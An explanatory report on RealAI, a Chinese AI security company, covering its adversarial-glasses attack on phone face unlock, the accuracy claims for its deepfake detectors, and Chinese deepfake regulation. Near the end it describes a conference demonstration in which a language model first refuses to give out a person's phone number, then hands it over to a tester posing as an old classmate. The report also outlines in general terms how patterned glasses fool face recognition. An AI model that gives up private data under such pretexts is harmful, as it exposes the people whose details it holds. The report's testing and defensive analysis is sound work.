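# How RealAI presents AI security risks to the Chinese public and officials

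## RealAI, its audiences and the risks it demonstrates

RealAI (瑞莱智慧) is a Beijing company that tests AI systems for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks on them. It also makes software for spotting deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI to imitate a real person. Its field, AI security (人工智能安全), covers protecting AI systems from attack and protecting people from the misuse of AI. The company publicly argues that this field matters. It has broken face recognition in tests, launched detectors at technology conferences and warned of deepfake fraud in the press.

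### The company

RealAI started in July 2018 with the backing of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026), a notice from the Chinese venture-capital news site 投中网. English-language coverage can misidentify the institute. *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (Notrice, 2024) gives its Chinese name correctly but translates it as the Institute for AI Industry Research, a different body at the same university.

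Tian Tian is RealAI's chief executive, and Xiao Zihao is a co-founder. Much of the company's academic standing comes from its chief scientist, Zhang Bo. In *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出*, a report for Science and Technology Daily, 马 (2021) introduces Zhang as a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who at the time headed the Tsinghua institute from which RealAI had grown.

RealAI (2025) claimed in a recruitment notice that it had served several hundred customers, including national ministries and state-owned enterprises, and listed its sectors as government services, finance, education and physical security. Sixth Tone's *China Has a Problem With AI Fraud* adds major banks, mobile networks and technology firms. Both accounts rely on the company's own claims. The notice sought engineers to work on both generating and detecting AI content, which is normal because detection teams need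 fakes to train and test their detectors.

RealAI also combines attack and defence in its newer business in large language models. *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026), a short profile in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), describes a "red-team" model, built to attack other models, which RealAI uses to probe the leading systems on the market. The company then sells guardrails against the risks it publicises, in the form of filters and controls that keep a language model's output within set rules.

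In July 2026 RealAI closed two funding rounds, B1 and B2, worth several hundred million yuan together. The investors included Xinglian Capital, a digital trade fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group and a seed fund of Tsinghua alumni. The money is to go mainly to developing and deploying "secure and trustworthy" large-model systems, and to opening a new market as companies bring such models into critical business. The stated purpose does not mention deepfakes. A second notice, *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (可, 2026), appeared in National Business Daily on the same day and gave the same investors and purpose nearly word for word, so both outlets probably worked from a company announcement and are not independent sources.

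The Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested in an earlier round, in April 2024. Government bodies can therefore be RealAI's conference audience, its customers and, through China Merchants Group, its part-owners.

### Third-generation AI and the word anquan

The company bases its public message on an idea from Zhang Bo. According to 马, Zhang proposed the term "third-generation AI" for AI that is safe, reliable and trustworthy, and treated safety as the necessary foundation of the field's next stage.

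The technical complaint behind such proposals is easier to pin down than the slogan. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) gives a closely related version of it. Systems that learn from very large amounts of data can handle a wide range of tasks, but they are fragile, hungry for data and computing power, and hard to interpret. The remedy on offer is a "dual drive" that joins data to human knowledge, so that a system rests on knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together. The reasoning goes roughly like this. A model that learns only from data will use any pattern that separates one category from another in its training set, including patterns no person would rely on, and an attacker can tamper with exactly those. If the model also had to respect what people know about faces, say, the attacker would have less to work with. (The numbering can confuse. *HCAI* counts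 today's deep learning as the third *wave* of AI, while Zhang's third *generation* is what ought to come next.)

RealAI's wording has changed over time. In 2021 it used the adjectives safe, reliable and trustworthy. Its 2025 recruitment notice added "extensible", and its 2026 funding notice used safe, reliable and "controllable". These are aims without thresholds that a product could pass or fail. RealAI also presented DeepReal, its deepfake detector for institutions, as a product of third-generation AI, which gave buyers some information about the research programme behind it but none about its error rate.

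"Safe" in those lists translates 安全 (*anquan*), which means both "security" and "safety". English speakers in the field tend to use "security" for protection against someone who intends harm, while "safety" also covers accidents and harmful behaviour by the system itself. Translators have to choose between the two words, and they choose differently. When RealAI announced RealBelieve, a deepfake detector for consumers, in June 2024, Sixth Tone described the firm as a start-up specialising in "AI security technology". Sun (2024), in *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*, called it an "AI safety company" and quoted Tian: "If we don't address AI safety now, we may not get another chance." The product flagged AI-made faces, text and sound, but an English reader could easily take the quote for a warning about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

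The range has widened since. In the Beijing Youth Daily profile, Tian calls RealAI an AI *anquan* company, and the profile goes on to list invented answers, bias, data leaks and malicious instructions slipped into a model's input. 央视网's *世界人工智能大会达成丰硕成果* (2026), from the website of China's state broadcaster, includes reports on the risk that AI agents escape human control under AI *anquan*. A speaker can therefore move from a scam call to a hacked camera to a runaway system while using the same word. This is ordinary Chinese usage, not a trick, but evidence about one of these risks does not apply to the others. For example, a good result in detecting face swaps does not show whether people can keep control of an autonomous agent.

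### The two forums

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly conference and trade exhibition in Shanghai. The city government has run it since 2018 with ministries in Beijing and two national science bodies, the China Association for Science and Technology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Since 2024 it has also been a high-level diplomatic meeting on AI governance.

The 2026 World AI Conference, held from 17 to 20 July, drew more than 400,000 visits, according to 龚 (2026), *2026世界人工智能大会闭幕 现场观众累计超40万人次*, a report for the Xinhua news agency. This figure counts entries, so someone who came on all four days may be counted four times. Official representatives came from more than 100 countries and international organisations. The conference also drew 177 purchasing groups, with intended purchases of about 20.36 billion yuan, a quarter more than the year before. 央视网 also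 reports 1,568 experts, nearly 160 forums and 4,486 exhibits, as well as 1.18 trillion yuan in credit that lenders intend to make available to innovative companies. The purchase and credit figures are both statements of intent and do not represent money spent.

More than 1,100 companies took part, on over 100,000 square metres of floor space, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026* (2026). The Beijing government's *Beijing's Hardcore Innovation Power Shines on Global AI Stage* (2026) reports that more than 100 of them came from Beijing. At an event that large, it helps a company to show something a passer-by can understand within a minute, and a swapped face is easier to understand quickly than a table of error rates.

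The Zhongguancun Forum, named after Beijing's technology district, covers science and technology in general. Its 2026 annual meeting ran from 25 to 29 March. 人民日报's *推动科技创新和产业创新深度融合* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's main newspaper, lists among the organisers the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning body), the industry ministry, the commission that supervises state-owned enterprises, and the national academies of sciences and engineering. With these organisers, a company on the forum's programme is speaking to the people who write industrial policy.

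The forum's name also covers many smaller events through the year. *2026科技创变者大会在京举办* (王, 2026) describes a two-day robotics event in September with keynote talks, twelve projects pitching for funding, closed-door meetings with nine investment institutions and live demonstrations. The forum also includes a start-up competition. According to 北京青年报's *第十届中关村国际前沿科技大赛启动* (2026), it has attracted more than 20,000 entries in ten years, and 18 companies that came up through it have since gone public. "Shown at the Zhongguancun Forum" may therefore mean a session in front of ministries or a pitch to venture capitalists.

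A company's activity at such an event matters as much as the venue. At an exhibit, visitors watch a product work, usually on material the exhibitor has picked. At the September event, a robot fetched bottled water in a mock supermarket, which showed only that it could fetch those bottles from that shelf. Some exhibits are more demanding. In a model pharmacy at WAIC 2026, three robots filled randomly generated orders, so their makers could not rehearse each one. A talk may involve no working system. The speaker describes a danger or a result, and the audience takes it on trust or looks it up later. At a product launch, the company announces a product, often with its own performance figures, which reporters repeat. None of these formats requires independent measurements, and a place on a state-backed programme does not replace them.

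### Deceiving a machine and deceiving a person

RealAI's demonstrations turn on two different kinds of deception, and press coverage does not always keep them apart.

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it. For example, a stranger might wear glasses with an odd printed pattern on the frame to get through an office door that opens by face recognition. A guard would still see a stranger, but the camera system would register an employee and open the door.

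It works because the system does not compare faces as people do. The model turns a picture *x* into a list of numbers, *f(x)*, and compares it with the list *f(t)* that it has stored for the employee. The door opens when the similarity of the two lists reaches a threshold *τ* that the maker has set:

sim(*f(x)*, *f(t)*) ≥ *τ*

The attacker looks for a change *δ* to the picture, within the area of the glasses, that raises sim(*f(x + δ)*, *f(t)*) above the threshold. A computer can search for such a change step by step, keeping the adjustments that raise the similarity. The attacker then has to print the result, which may fail because of the ink, the lighting or the angle of the head. RealAI used this kind of attack in 2021 to unlock 19 phones with printed glasses.

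Deepfakes can deceive people. 马 defines them as the use of deep learning to imitate or forge sound and video, including cloned voices, swapped faces and manipulated expressions. In an everyday case, a fraudster uses a son's face and voice on a video call to ask his mother for an urgent transfer. The sums can be far larger than a family's savings. Sixth Tone mentions a Hong Kong fraud of more than $25 million.

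Deepfakes can also fool machines. *新青年创业场｜当AI迅速发展，谁来做那个守门人* (温, 2026), a Beijing Youth Daily video feature that casts RealAI as a "gatekeeper", reports that criminals play synthetic video on a high-definition display to get past face recognition. The forged face also looks like the victim to people, unlike the face of the stranger in the printed glasses.

The defences differ accordingly. The mother can hang up and ring her son back. The system behind the camera needs liveness detection, which checks that the camera is facing a live person rather than a photo, screen or mask. Neither measure fixes a recognition model that misreads a printed pattern on a live person's face. A successful glasses attack also doesn't show how often scam calls succeed.

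### Questions to put to a demonstration

Anyone watching one of these demonstrations, or reading about it afterwards, should try to get answers to the following.

- What exactly did the company attack or detect? "Face recognition" is too broad an answer. A phone's lock screen and a bank's identity check may run different models with different liveness checks. With a detector, it matters which kinds of fake it faced and which tools made them.

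- Under what conditions? For an attack, this means how many tries the attacker had, whether the attacker held a good photo of the victim or knew how the model worked, and whether the victim's phone was in the attacker's hands. For a detector, it means above all who chose the clips.

- Who measured the result? It may have been the company, a customer or an independent laboratory. Several newspapers carrying one figure do not count as several measurements.

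- How often did it fail? One success on stage is compatible with fifty failures beforehand. A detector can fail by passing a fake or by flagging something genuine, and a single accuracy figure can hide either.

- Who gains if the audience believes it? The vendor does, and so do its investors. That is a reason to look for an outside measurement, not a reason to dismiss the claim. The maker of a phone that has just failed a test gains if people *don't* believe it, and its denials need the same checking.

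## The 2021 test that unlocked 19 phones with printed glasses

In January 2021 RealAI announced that a tester wearing glasses with a printed pattern had unlocked 19 Android phones set up to recognise someone else. The company released this test to the media rather than exhibiting it at a forum.

### What RealAI reported

RealAI tested an iPhone 11 and 19 Android phones, according to Kang (2021) in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*. The Android phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from low-end models to flagships, including one flagship released only the month before. The researchers took a photo of the target, computed a pattern for the area around the eyes, and attached a print of it to a pair of glasses. When a tester wore the glasses and faced the phones, all 19 Android phones unlocked, but the iPhone did not.

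RealAI's researchers told Lan Tianming of the Xinhua Daily Telegraph that, once the glasses were on, the team broke the face unlocking of 19 phone models within 15 minutes. A website of the People's Daily group also carried the March 2021 article. The 15 minutes given in reports of the test therefore covers all 19 phones, an average of about 47 seconds each, but excludes the time needed to compute and print the pattern.

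RealAI also said it had passed the face checks of more than ten finance and government-service apps. The most serious claim is that the team impersonated a phone's owner and opened a bank account online. Kang writes that this happened, but in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph the researchers said that someone who also had the owner's ID number and other personal details *could* do it. The bank account is therefore best treated as something RealAI said was possible. Neither article names the bank or the apps, or says how many apps the team tried without success.

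### How the pattern works

The glasses work like those in the office-door example: the pattern moves the list of numbers that the model computes for the wearer towards the list stored for the phone's owner. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered picture as

*x′* = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *p*

Here *x* is the camera's picture of the wearer without the pattern, and *p* is the pattern. *M* is a mask, a grid the size of the picture with 1 where the pattern sits and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, so the pattern replaces the picture in that area and leaves the rest of the face unchanged. The model receives the result, *x′*.

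A common way to compare the two lists is their cosine similarity:

*S* = *f(x′)* · *f(t)* / (‖*f(x′)*‖ ‖*f(t)*‖)

The model is *f*, and *t* is the picture of the owner. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. The bars give a list's length when it is drawn as an arrow. *S* is 1 when both arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The attacker looks for a *p* that raises *S* to the phone's threshold *τ*.

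Real lists are long, but two numbers can show the idea. Suppose the owner's list is (1, 0), the wearer's is (0.28, 0.96) and the threshold is 0.7. The similarity is 0.28, so the phone stays locked. If the pattern shifts the wearer's list to (0.8, 0.6), the similarity rises to 0.8 and the phone opens.

This search is simplest when the attacker can see inside the model. Phone makers don't normally allow that, so attackers often work out the pattern on a substitute model and hope it also works on the phone. Wang and colleagues list transferring patterns to confidential commercial systems among the field's unsolved problems, so it seems surprising that the glasses unlocked all 19 phones. Zhang Xudong, a senior product manager at RealAI, offered a likely explanation in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph: the industry relies on a few fixed face-recognition methods that closely resemble one another. A pattern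 that fools one system may therefore work on many others.

### What 19 out of 19 shows

RealAI tested complete phones, which is more demanding than the tests in much of the research. In a typical laboratory study, researchers photograph someone wearing the pattern and feed the pictures to an open-source model or a commercial online service. Wang and colleagues cite 26 works for laboratory tests of this kind and only four for tests on complete systems in uncontrolled conditions. RealAI's result is good evidence that the attack can work on products people buy, and in this sample paying more for an Android phone did not help.

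The test is weaker evidence about how often the attack works. If the 19 phones had been independent random draws, a true success rate below about 85% would have produced 19 successes less than one time in twenty. But RealAI chose the phones, and if Zhang is right about the industry, they may have used only a handful of different recognition methods. Java Architect Essentials' *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack*, an undated summary of a repost, says the team enrolled the same face on every phone. If one tester also wore the glasses throughout, the test covered only one pair of faces, and some pairs are easier to confuse than others. 21CTO's *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes*, another summary of a repost, mentions further tests with other users and phones but gives no numbers.

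Several facts that a buyer or an official would want are missing from all these accounts:

- The number of attempts per phone. 21CTO says each phone opened within seconds, and an average of 47 seconds leaves room for several tries. A phone that asks for a passcode after a few failures would stop a slower attacker.

- Failures before the reported run, including patterns that did not work.

- The lighting and the distance from the camera. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, a 2024 paper on a rival method, note that attacks with visible patterns are sensitive to their surroundings.

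- Which of the Android phones, if any, had depth sensors.

- Replies from the manufacturers.

RealAI also does not appear to have compared the glasses with an ordinary photo, which may be the most important gap. Many phones unlock when shown a plain printed photo of their owner. Speight, the smartphone expert at the British consumer organisation Which?, reported in 2026 that this method had fooled 133 of the 208 phones (64%) its labs had tested since October 2022. The share rose from 53% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, then fell to 63% in 2025. An earlier Which? press release, *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, names Honor, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi among the brands affected. Nearly half of the late-model Android phones in a Dutch consumer test, including some of Huawei's, also failed, according to Tom's Guide's *See Which Phones Can Be Unlocked by Photos*.

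These tests covered other phones, so their rates don't apply directly to RealAI's 19, but some of those 19 could well have been unlocked with a plain photo. The fairest comparison would have been a second pair of glasses printed with an unaltered picture of the owner's eyes. If those had worked equally well, the phones would still have been insecure, but the computed pattern would have added little.

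RealAI carried out the only measurement. The articles repeat its result and don't confirm it.

### Depth sensing and liveness detection

The iPhone most likely resisted the attack because it also checks depth. Speight explains that most Android phones take a flat picture of the face, while Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots and builds a depth map from them. A printed pattern changes the colours that a camera records, but it barely affects the depth map because the nose, cheeks and jaw around it keep the wearer's own shape.

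One iPhone isn't enough to settle the matter, because it differs from the Android phones in software as well as sensors, but an older test suggests the same thing. Forbes reporter Thomas Brewster had a model of his head 3D-printed and held it up to four Android phones and an iPhone X. It unlocked all four Android phones but not the iPhone X, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Since a printed head has roughly the right shape, the iPhone was presumably checking finer detail or something besides shape.

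Face ID has also been bypassed with modified glasses. Schneier's *Bypassing Apple FaceID's Liveness Detection Feature* describes a 2019 demonstration in which attackers had to put glasses with tape over the lenses on the phone's unconscious owner. The glasses defeated only the check that stops someone from unlocking a phone with its sleeping owner's face, so the demonstration did not show that a stranger could pass as the owner.

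Depth sensing makes face recognition considerably harder to fool, but researchers have since tried to attack it directly. In *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) found that existing attacks seldom succeeded against depth-based systems in the real world. Earlier methods had ignored head movements and the uneven way skin reflects light. The team then designed an attack that accounts for skin reflection and targets systems that measure depth with projected light.

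A phone can also do fairly well without it. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use a flat picture with more advanced machine learning, and Speight considers them safe enough for banking and payments. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed the photo test that the S25 range had failed. However, Which? tested the phones with photos, not patterned glasses.

*Review on face liveness detection* (2022), a Chinese survey, finds that the most accurate methods combine several kinds of sensor data, and calls for more work on unfamiliar types of attack. A simple movement test may not catch someone wearing printed glasses, because the wearer is alive and can nod on request. A check that examines the surface of the face closely may still detect print where skin or clear glass should be.

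*Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025), a conference paper, reports that this second kind of check, anti-spoofing, catches a substantial number of adversarial examples designed to fool recognition alone. The authors therefore built an attack on both models at once. Changes to the picture that help fool one model can make it harder to fool the other, so the method rebalances the two goals at each step of the search. It also aims for changes that work on models the attacker has not seen. The authors report better results than earlier attacks, but that comparison doesn't show how often the attack would unlock a phone on sale.

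The best evidence of how often a combined system can be fooled comes from a simpler attack. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, tested a chain of three checks: anti-spoofing, picture quality and face matching. They showed the system a printed photo of the target under coloured light chosen to mislead it. The light fooled the anti-spoofing model more than 96% of the time, and the attack passed all three checks 88% of the time. These laboratory results show that combined systems can still be fooled, but they apply only partly to RealAI's glasses. The photo already showed the right person, so it was likely to pass face matching, while a stranger in glasses has to fool that check as well.

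### The practical threat

Cao and colleagues also surveyed people working in the industry, who saw simple, cheap attacks as more dangerous than sophisticated ones that are hard to notice. A thief alone with a stolen phone doesn't need to look inconspicuous. Zhang Xudong, a manager at RealAI, took a similar view in 2021, telling the Xinhua Daily Telegraph that attackers were mostly defeating liveness checks with fake faces, while adversarial examples were a gradually emerging threat. Criminals in a Shanghai case that the newspaper covered had used doctored video. The glasses test therefore drew attention to a real weakness, though by RealAI's own account attackers mostly exploited a different one.

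Simple attacks still work on some face-recognition locks. Consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei tested 30 models of smart lock and opened three face-recognition locks with photos, according to OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary. The summary doesn't give the number of models that used face recognition, so the failure rate for those locks can't be calculated.

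The harm an attacker can do with an unlocked phone depends on its apps. Speight notes that most British banking apps, and Google Wallet, can recognise a low-security face unlock. A thief could still read private messages and use the owner's email to reset passwords. Manufacturers often told Which? that they had never offered face unlock as their strongest protection. Motorola described it as mainly a convenience, and OnePlus pointed to a notice that users must read before switching it on. HMD, which makes Nokia phones, said in Which?'s *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* that its face unlock had no privileges in other companies' apps. These replies concern later photo tests, but RealAI's result also raises the question of what phone makers have promised.

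Apps that run their own face check are a separate target. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) describes a common design in which the phone takes the picture and a server verifies it. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (2023) reported that its researchers found security flaws in 11 of 18 software kits for adding face recognition to mobile apps. Even if a bank made its recognition model resistant to printed patterns, attackers could still exploit the software around it.

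### RealAI's proposed remedy

RealAI's researchers suggested that face-recognition applications add a module to detect adversarial examples during authentication. The module would check each picture for signs of a pattern made to mislead the model, and reject suspicious pictures whatever their similarity score. Zhang also urged that services that handle secrets or affect large numbers of people be repaired first, and wanted more phone makers to support 3D face recognition.

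The company had a commercial interest in the first suggestion because it sells protection against attacks on AI systems. It launched DeepReal about six months later, but 马 presents that product as a detector of forged images, which is a different task from spotting a printed pattern on a real face. As a software company, it would not obviously gain sales from the advice about 3D recognition, and the iPhone result gives that advice some support.

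A checking module could help, but an attacker can search for a pattern that also fools it, much as the 2025 paper did with anti-spoofing models. The module may also reject the phone's owner. At 50 unlocks a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would lock the owner out about once every two days. RealAI's published advice included neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, and a buyer would need both, measured on attacks the vendor had not chosen.

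## What RealAI has shown and told officials at the forums

RealAI launched its deepfake detector DeepReal during WAIC 2021, which ran from 8 to 10 July. RealAI was now making claims about its own product, whereas the glasses test had exposed a weakness in other companies' products.

### The DeepReal launch

马 reports that DeepReal handles images of various formats and quality. RealAI expected customers to use it to find fake content online, check face pictures in people's records and test whether photographic evidence is authentic.

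At the launch, RealAI's detector was said to need only 30 milliseconds per frame and to be more than 99% accurate, both on academic datasets and on online fakes made with common tools such as ZAO, a face-swapping app that was a craze in China in 2019. 马 introduces both figures with "data show" and names no laboratory, customer or test report, so they most likely came from RealAI. The inclusion of ZAO fakes counts in the company's favour, because a detector tested only on researchers' fakes would be less useful to a platform or a police force. But 马 doesn't give the number of images in the test or explain whether DeepReal had trained on fakes from the same apps.

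The speed is easier to interpret. One minute of video at 25 frames per second contains 1,500 frames, so a check of every frame takes

60 × 25 × 0.03 s = 45 s

DeepReal would therefore finish before the clip ended. At 60 frames per second, the same minute of video would take 108 seconds to process, and the detector would fall behind. This matters most on a live video call. Sun reported that RealAI later launched RealBelieve for this kind of use.

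At 45 seconds a clip, a platform checking 100,000 one-minute clips a day would need 53 machines running around the clock. Checking one frame per second would reduce that to about two machines but could miss a brief forgery. These estimates assume that each machine handles one frame at a time and that the 30 milliseconds include opening the video and finding the face. 马 doesn't mention the hardware.

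### What "99% accurate" leaves open

The launch report doesn't define accuracy, which usually means the share of all items, genuine and fake, that a detector classifies correctly. The omission matters because this figure depends on what proportion of the items are fake. If 100 out of 100,000 pictures are fake, a program that labels every picture genuine is 99.9% accurate but detects none of the fakes.

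A test with equal numbers of genuine and fake pictures avoids that problem, but its accuracy figure still doesn't separate missed fakes from false alarms, which matters to a police force buying a detector. A detector that makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake pictures is 99% accurate whether it misses 20 fakes and flags no genuine pictures, or catches every fake and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine pictures.

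A detector that is right 99% of the time on both genuine and fake items would catch 99 of the 100 fakes in a set of 100,000 items. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the 99,900 genuine items, or 999, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, would be correct. The 99% rates are assumed, because RealAI did not publish separate accuracy figures for DeepReal on genuine and fake items.

The general formula is

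share of alarms that are correct = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

where *r* is the base rate (the share of fakes among the items checked), *d* is the share of fakes that the detector catches and *a* is the share of genuine items that it flags by mistake. With *d* and *a* fixed, everything turns on *r*.

Banks can face a much higher base rate than one in a thousand. Peng Jin of Ant Digital, a Chinese company that sells face verification, said that 10 in every 100 face checks at South-East Asian banks were fake at the 2024 peak, according to 环球网 (2025). Peng said the rate had since fallen to 4 in 100 at the banks using Ant's product. The table shows how the assumed detector would perform at those rates, and when half the items are fake.

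| Fakes per 100,000 items | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 4,000 | 3,960 | 960 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |

The same software could therefore work well at a bank under attack but swamp a video platform with false alarms. It could still help the platform, because staff would check about 1,100 items instead of 100,000 and the software would miss only one fake. RealAI's vice-president, Tang Jiayu, said at the launch that the naked eye struggles to recognise deepfakes, so staff would need other evidence to judge the flagged items, such as the original file or a second recording of the same event.

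If the 1% false-alarm rate applies to each frame, the rate for whole videos could be much higher. A one-minute clip sampled once a second gives the detector 60 frames to check. If the errors were independent and one flagged frame were enough to raise an alarm, about 45% of genuine clips would set it off. In practice, errors would cluster because frames from one clip resemble each other, and a sensible system would require more than one suspicious frame. A buyer still needs to know whether "99%" refers to frames or whole videos.

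Such claims can be hard to interpret, and Ant's own figures are an example. Peng put recognition accuracy at 99.9% and said the share of identity checks blocked at the banks had fallen from 50% to 3%. If 4 checks in 100 are fake and a bank blocks only 3, at least one fake gets through, so accuracy can be at most 99%. The figures must cover different sets of checks or use different definitions.

### How detectors cope with commercial fakes

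A detector's score on familiar data is a poor guide to its score on fakes from an unfamiliar tool. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection*. They built a collection called RedFace, with more than 60,000 forged images and 1,000 forged videos, from nine commercial online platforms. They chose these platforms because they reasoned that most people who make deepfakes use a ready-made service rather than reproduce a method from a research paper.

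The team started with 7,411 clear, mostly front-facing photos of 1,023 celebrities. They swapped faces, edited features such as glasses or hair colour, and transferred one person's expressions to another's face (reenactment). They also generated new faces from text descriptions. They kept only the results that looked realistic.

They then trained six published detectors, each on the kind of data its designers had used, and tested them on RedFace without further training. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

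| Detector | Original type of data | RedFace face swaps | RedFace reenactment | RedFace synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 98.78 | 36.70 | 71.13 | 49.22 |
| CViT | 91.50 | 59.55 | 68.43 | 51.32 |
| F3Net | 99.95 | 51.06 | 57.51 | 49.40 |
| GramNet | 88.14 | 45.53 | 66.58 | 83.30 |
| DIRE | 98.95 | 72.72 | 81.26 | 79.66 |
| UFD | 98.00 | 67.95 | 52.00 | 44.15 |

Four of the detectors had scored 98% or more on their original data, roughly the level RealAI claimed for DeepReal. On commercial face swaps, the best of those four scored 73% and the worst 37%. Of the six detectors, all but UFD did better on reenacted faces than on face swaps. The team suggests this is because reenactment frames resemble the older video collections used to train several of the detectors.

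Retraining detectors on one type of RedFace fake improved their results on that type, but Xception, CViT and F3Net then fell to about the level of guessing on the other types. Social networks also compress pictures, which can erase the traces a detector looks for. The team measured this effect using a score called AUC. A score of 100 means the detector ranks every fake as more suspicious than every genuine picture, and 50 is no better than chance. On reenacted faces, DIRE's score fell from 99.84 under mild compression to 35.68 under severe compression, while UFD's fell only from 96.16 to 93.02.

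Shi and colleagues did not test DeepReal, and RealAI may have trained it on far more varied fakes than a university group can collect. The team also chose convincing forgeries, which are a harder test than a random sample. The percentages in the table therefore can't be used as estimates for DeepReal, but they are a good reason for a buyer to ask for a trial on recent fakes, made with tools the vendor didn't choose and compressed in the same way as the buyer's own pictures.

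Such a trial would also go out of date. Peng said that Ant's detection algorithms need updating every few days to keep pace with new forgeries. He said some attackers hold a fake image up to the camera, while others break into the camera system and feed in a prepared video. A check for screens and masks would miss the second kind of attack because nothing fake is held up to the camera. Ant has released a collection of 1.8 million deepfake items covering 88 forgery techniques, which outside testers could use, though it still reflects Ant's choices about what to include.

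### The advice to regulators

Tian Tian gave two reasons for governments to worry about deepfakes. Convincing forgeries put the work of police and courts at risk because they rely on images as evidence. He also warned that states could use deepfakes in information warfare to smear politicians, damage relations between countries and even disrupt military or intelligence operations. Ma reports no actual case of either kind and doesn't specify whether Tian was speaking on stage or to the reporter. The remarks reached officials at least through Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper.

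A detector needs different strengths for the two dangers. A court usually has a few disputed clips and time to ask where each came from. The serious error there may be a false alarm that discredits genuine evidence. A forged speech by a head of state can spread within hours, so a correct answer that comes late is of little use. RealAI's launch figures are a poor guide to either situation because they came from academic data and fakes made with apps. An intelligence service can build its own tools and test its forgeries against known detectors before releasing them.

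Tang said that human moderators could no longer cope and that forgers adapted to detection. New forgery methods keep appearing, content changes as it travels online, and detection models have structural flaws. He therefore advised regulators to set up specialist technical teams for detection and to keep upgrading their tools.

RealAI stood to gain from this advice, since a regulator with a detection team is a likely customer for a detector. But the RedFace results and Ant's experience support the call for constant updates. Tang's argument also weakens the 99% figure from the July 2021 launch, because if new methods keep appearing, that figure applies only to the fakes of that time.

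Chinese researchers still regard the problem as open. In *深度伪造人脸检测技术发展与应用综述*, a review of deepfake face detection, Li, Feng and colleagues list performance on unfamiliar fakes among the main directions for future work. They also call for more detailed industry regulation and for detectors that can explain their results, which would help a court that has to give reasons for rejecting a video. Some newer systems combine images with text to do this.

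China had begun to regulate deepfakes before RealAI gave its advice, as Tian acknowledged at the launch. Since January 2020, rules on online audio and video services have required conspicuous labels on inauthentic material made with deep learning, and required the services to use technology that can identify it. The deep-synthesis provisions, which followed in January 2023, require providers to label face swaps, cloned voices and similar content that could mislead the public. Providers must also prompt anyone who edits another person's face or voice to get that person's consent.

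More detailed labelling measures, in effect since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-made content in many settings and a hidden label in each file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture or sound. Platforms must check that metadata. If they find no hidden label and the uploader has not declared AI use, but other traces suggest it, they can mark the item as suspected AI content.

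Tang wanted regulators to build their own capacity to detect fakes, whereas these rules mostly place duties on the companies that generate or distribute content. Under either approach, somebody has to judge the file itself if a fraudster strips the label or uses a tool that never adds one. The base-rate problem applies here too, because a platform with few unlabelled fakes and a 1% false-alarm rate would mark many genuine videos as "suspected". The 2020 duty to use detection technology came before RealAI's advice, and although some of the other rules came after it, that timing doesn't show that the company shaped them.

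### Other official stages

The World Internet Conference, a state-backed event held yearly in Wuzhen, in eastern China, since 2014, also recognised RealAI. The conference included RealAI's "New Generation of Safe, Reliable, and Controllable Artificial Intelligence Platform" among its achievements for 2021. According to China Daily, RealAI was the main developer and Tsinghua University provided technical support. The platform combined deepfake detection, tools for attacking and defending AI systems, and privacy computing, which lets organisations analyse data without revealing it to one another.

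The entry calls the technology world-leading and credits it with "great economic and social benefits" in government, finance, industry and critical infrastructure. It includes no test result, named customer or sum of money, and its tone suggests that the developers supplied the text. The listing is evidence of official standing. The conference became an international organisation in July 2022, and its founders include China's national computer emergency response team, the sort of body RealAI would want to sell to.

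Apart from the 2021 launch, RealAI's exhibits and talks at WAIC and the Zhongguancun Forum are unconfirmed, though the company may well have appeared at either in other years.

Yijian 2.0, a WAIC 2023 exhibit that could be mistaken for RealAI's work, came from Ant Group. *从实验室走向应用场，秀出新技能*, Wenhui Bao's preview of the event, describes it as an "assessor" that tests whether large language models are safe. In the demonstration, Yijian asked a model for the phone number of the model's owner, Wang Xiaoming, and the model refused on privacy grounds. Yijian then posed as an old classmate who had lost touch, and the model gave the number.

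Stand staff told the newspaper that Yijian could generate millions of such trick questions using more than ten techniques, and then write a report for the model's developer. Visitors saw one refusal and one leak, which made the danger easy to grasp but did not show how often the model would fail. RealAI now sells similar testing with its red-team model, so it has had a large competitor in this area since at least 2023.

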